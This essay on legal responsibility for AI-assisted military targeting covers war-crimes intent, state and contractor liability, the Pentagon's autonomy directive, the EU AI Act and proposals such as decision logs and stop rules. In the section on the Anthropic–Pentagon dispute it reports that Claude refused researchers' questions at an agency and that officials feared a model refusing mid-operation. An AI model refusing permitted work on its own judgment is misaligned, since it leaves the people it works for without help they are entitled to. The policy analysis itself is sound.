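Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war, but it is not automatically a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge, and Article 32 makes a mistake about the facts a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The warehouse approver meant to destroy a fuel depot, so they did not intend to attack a civilian building.

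A prosecutor cannot secure a conviction by combining the data maintainer's knowledge of the old entry with the approver's decision to attack. Some American courts have convicted companies by combining what several employees knew, but the ICC tries only individuals. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. He is writing about weapons that choose their own targets, but the warehouse strike, which a person approved, raises the same difficulty.

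Prosecutors would have an easier task if they only had to prove recklessness. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. In 2003, in the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. ICC judges, however, have read Article 30 to exclude recklessness. The following table applies these rules to the commander.

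| What the commander knew about the warehouse | ICC | Yugoslavia tribunal | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was civilian | War crime | War crime | Murder |
| It might well be civilian, and he had no good reason to take the risk | Probably no war crime | War crime | Possibly manslaughter |
| Nothing, but a careful officer would have found out | No war crime | No war crime | Possibly dereliction of duty or negligent homicide |
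| Nothing, and a careful officer would not have found out | No war crime | No war crime | No offence |

The UN mission's finding on Minab, that US forces were aware of a substantial risk, belongs in the second row. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely. As the last column shows, carelessness can be an offence without being a war crime, but the military itself decides whether to bring charges.

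Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is right, and that nobody should face criminal liability for acts in war unless someone acted wilfully. She also sees a loophole, because people accused of recklessness can reply that accidents happen in war.

It is hard to say what counts as awareness of a risk when a commander approves a long list. Suppose he knows that one in twenty old entries is wrong. If he approves a single old entry, the chance of attacking the wrong building is 5%. If he approves 100, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that he was practically certain to hit a civilian building. His lawyer could reply that this reasoning would make every large campaign criminal, since each is practically certain to include a mistake. The lawyer is right that near-certainty of a mistake somewhere on the list can't be enough.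 It makes more sense to ask whether the commander had a practical way to reduce the risk and a good reason for not using it.

Command responsibility does not solve this problem, because it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the ICC statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which would fit the conduct of a commander who set an impossible pace. But if the approver made an honest mistake and so committed no crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28 either. Prosecutors could still charge him for his own order, but they would then have to prove his own intent.

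### When the state is responsible

State responsibility is the closest the law comes to solving the problem of many hands, because a state is responsible for the official conduct of all its soldiers. Victims have to show that the state's forces broke an international obligation, but they don't have to identify who made the mistake or, usually, prove anyone's intent. In the warehouse case, the law attributes both the data maintainer's knowledge and the approver's signature to the same state. If the army as a whole could feasibly have checked the building and didn't, it broke Article 57 even if each person has a good excuse.

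The state owes nothing under this rule if it did everything feasible and still hit the wrong building. Even when the state broke the law, victims may have no court that can hear their claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and American law shields the government from claims arising from wartime combat. Crootof adds that a finding against a state does not guarantee compensation for individual civilians.

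### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support systems

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

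The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation, according to Lyngaas. This makes some sense, because a crew defending a ship against missiles cannot deliberate as long as staff planning an attack on a warehouse. But it also means that nobody can use the phrase to show that ninety seconds is too short. The Australian Army's website The Cove lists the directive's wording alongside similar language from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). These phrases don't specify how long a person needs or what they must be able to see.

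The directive probably doesn't cover most decision-support systems. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A platform that recommends targets is not itself a weapon. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports the Red Cross's similar view that a system using AI only for intelligence analysis isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon. A lawyer could still argue that the platform counts as semi-autonomous, because semi-autonomous weapons may point out possible targets to their operators. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what they mean.

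A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack, but in October 2026 Congress had still not settled the final text of the annual defence act. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that states at the UN are preparing an instrument, possibly including a binding protocol, on how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons. The instrument would probably not cover systems that only make recommendations. A human sign-off could therefore exempt a system from the strictest rules even if the approver has no time to check anything.

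#### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). After the deadline passed in early September, Military Times still cited the 2023 version in its report on the congressional hearing about military AI.

The memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the duties it attaches to this phrase concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. They do not include checking whether a foreign building is civilian. The memorandum also states that nobody can enforce it against the government in court. Nguyen and Horowitz, in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe it as placing accountability within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A Pentagon official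 similarly told CNN that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

A separate document on how US forces choose targets, which the Pentagon revised in April without publishing, may eventually make sign-off less important. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

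The Pentagon's broader principles for responsible AI apply to decision-support systems, but they come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials in charge of ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use (WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The division that helps teach staff these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage, so we can't tell from the survey how common these problems are.

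### What protects the vendor and the model provider

Victims might prefer to sue the companies, but American law makes this difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who had drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its maker over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

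- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The warehouse vendor might fail the first condition if the army bought a standard product and never approved the screen layout. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to be honest, but only about dangers they already know, so a model provider that never tests its model on outdated records has nothing to disclose.

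The US government and its contractors can also be protected from lawsuits over combat. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because Congress had excluded claims arising from combat, and the court extended the same protection to the companies. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection covers contractors.

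Contractors may also receive an indemnity, which means the government pays if someone wins a claim against them. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so the harm from defects falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. In her view, vendors still make dependable products because they want the next contract. This incentive is weaker for defects that never come to light.

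Contracts can also divide the work of checking. Palantir's contracts reportedly make the government responsible for the quality of Maven's data. This is reasonable for the accuracy of a record, because a software company can't send someone to look at a warehouse. But it leaves open who must make sure the approver sees how old the record is. A contract could assign this to the vendor by requiring the software to show the record's date beside every recommendation and to issue an alert when two sources disagree.

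#### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A model provider can restrict what customers do with its model. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, according to AP. Defence Secretary Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon had already adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Neither limit would forbid a model from ranking targets for a person to approve, so both would have allowed the warehouse recommendation.

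In March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" could compromise a system. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

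On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the government did not need to show bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court considered this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

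Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety. The California judge had concluded the opposite about the government's motive.

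Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under FASCSA, despite the California ruling.

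The June memorandum goes further by requiring contract clauses, or other means, to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The argument is that a commander cannot answer for an operation if a supplier can switch off his tools during it. But a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw could only warn the government and wait for permission to fix it. If the government takes this much control over a model, it should also take more responsibility for what happens. Crootof thinks we shouldn't expect private companies to guard against the misuse of military AI.

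### Civilian systems under EU law

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for this kind of chain than Directive 3000.09 does, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act applies to "high-risk" civilian uses, which include many medical devices and decisions about credit or welfare benefits.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article mentions automation bias by name. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and make sure any input data they control is relevant. A hospital that gave a pathologist ten seconds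 per image would have trouble showing that it had provided the necessary support, but neither article sets a minimum time.

Under Article 25, a firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or turns another system to a high-risk use. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If a hospital platform contained another firm's model, for example, the two firms would have to specify who explains the model's limits.

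For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because, in the crew experiment, two people watching the same displays missed as many errors as one person did. Two people checking separately could still make the same mistake if both compare the face with the same mislabelled photograph.

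These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them.

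Under the directive, a company's liability to the victim also doesn't shrink because someone else contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends the wrong treatment and a hurried doctor approves it, the vendor can't use the doctor's signature to reduce what it owes the patient. The directive helps the patient less when the software works properly but the hospital's own records are wrong, because the software is then defective only if it should have caught the mistake.

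### Proposals for assigning responsibility

At the September hearing, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn explained that an approval button does not prove control, because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system and investigators can trace its decisions. Other proposals would assign duties in advance or hold someone liable afterwards.

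#### One responsible officer

An army could name one officer to answer for each target list. This would prevent the reviewer and the approver from each leaving the check to the other, and investigators would know where to start. But the officer could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. To avoid this, the officer would need the power to remove targets, demand newer evidence and slow the pace, and their superiors would have to record any decision to overrule them.

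The Pentagon already uses this method to speed up approvals. Hegseth's September 2026 memo on supplying troops with anti-drone defences gives every approval step a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeals. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This rule may be sensible for defensive equipment that has already passed its tests, but in targeting it would favour hurried approvals.

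#### Expiry dates on target data

Under this proposal, nobody could nominate a building as a target unless someone had confirmed its use within, say, the past year. If 2% of military buildings became civilian each year, about 10% of five-year-old entries would be wrong, compared with at most 2% of those confirmed within the past year. Rechecking the data maintainer's 9,000 entries every year would take 3,000 hours at twenty minutes each, or about two full-time jobs. At two hours each, it would take about eleven full-time jobs.

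Staff under pressure might renew dates without checking, so each renewal should name the new evidence, such as a recent satellite image. A commander might object that the rule would protect a real depot whose entry expired the day before a war. The army could let him override the expiry date for a particular building if he signed a written reason. Signing a reason would be harder to do thoughtlessly than dismissing a warning, and the signature would later show who took the risk.

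#### Decision logs

A useful log would record what the approver saw, how long they looked, which version of the model made the recommendation and how old its data were. The Pentagon has adopted part of this idea for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that write code with AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and must treat the AI's code as unverified. The developers remain fully accountable for the result. If the same approach were applied to targeting, approvers would treat the AI's ranking of a building as an unconfirmed claim.

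Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist who testified at the hearing, warned that investigators may not be able to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation. They could still learn from a log that nobody opened the warehouse's record. The log should also include the commander's decisions about pace and staffing, so that blame does not fall on the approver alone. Logs would be of little use to victims if they remained secret.

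#### Independent audits and a stop rule

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the use of an AI system in comparable missions. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. The rule is based on a software engineering practice in which a team stops releasing new versions once its service has failed too often.

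Such a rule would give commanders a reason to check targets before a strike, because they could lose the system after a bad one. It could also give them a reason to dispute or conceal civilian deaths. An enemy might stage false evidence to have the system suspended, and the staff might make more mistakes without it. A short suspension limited to one type of target, such as fixed buildings with old records, would reduce these risks.

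Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International made a more modest proposal at the hearing. She wanted the Pentagon to state whether AI was involved when it reports civilian casualties to Congress, which it already has to do every year. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the Pentagon to review after each operation whether AI had identified the targets correctly. Both proposals need people to carry them out, but in May the inspector general found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended.

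#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company or an army would have to pay for harm even if no one proved it had been careless. The families of people killed in the warehouse would not need to find out whether the designer, the analyst or the approver was at fault. If the vendor had to pay, it would have a strong reason to display the date.

The effect of liability depends on who ultimately pays. If the government indemnifies the vendor, the vendor loses its incentive to be careful. If it doesn't, the vendor will probably raise its price to cover the risk, and a small company may not bid at all. Making only the vendor liable also gives the commander no reason to slow down. Making the army liable would cover the whole chain, but the treasury would pay. The law would work better if the money came from the budget of the command that ordered the strike.

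#### Compensation for accidents in war

Crootof proposes mechanisms to compensate civilians for accidental harm in war. She writes that neither international nor domestic law now gives them a remedy, and that a war crimes conviction would not guarantee one. Compensation would also formally recognise what happened to the victims. She thinks it would give institutions another reason to prevent mistakes, which careless leaders might find harder to undermine than an internal policy.

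This proposal suits the warehouse case well, because the families could receive money even if every participant had a complete excuse. However, the incentive may be weak. The United States paid a little over $200,000 for each person killed on Iran Air Flight 655. At a similar rate, the 156 deaths in Minab would cost between $30 million and $40 million, little compared with the cost of a war. Commanders might also come to regard payment as the price of attacking quickly. Compensation should therefore not replace an investigation, and families who accept it should keep their right to know who approved the strike.
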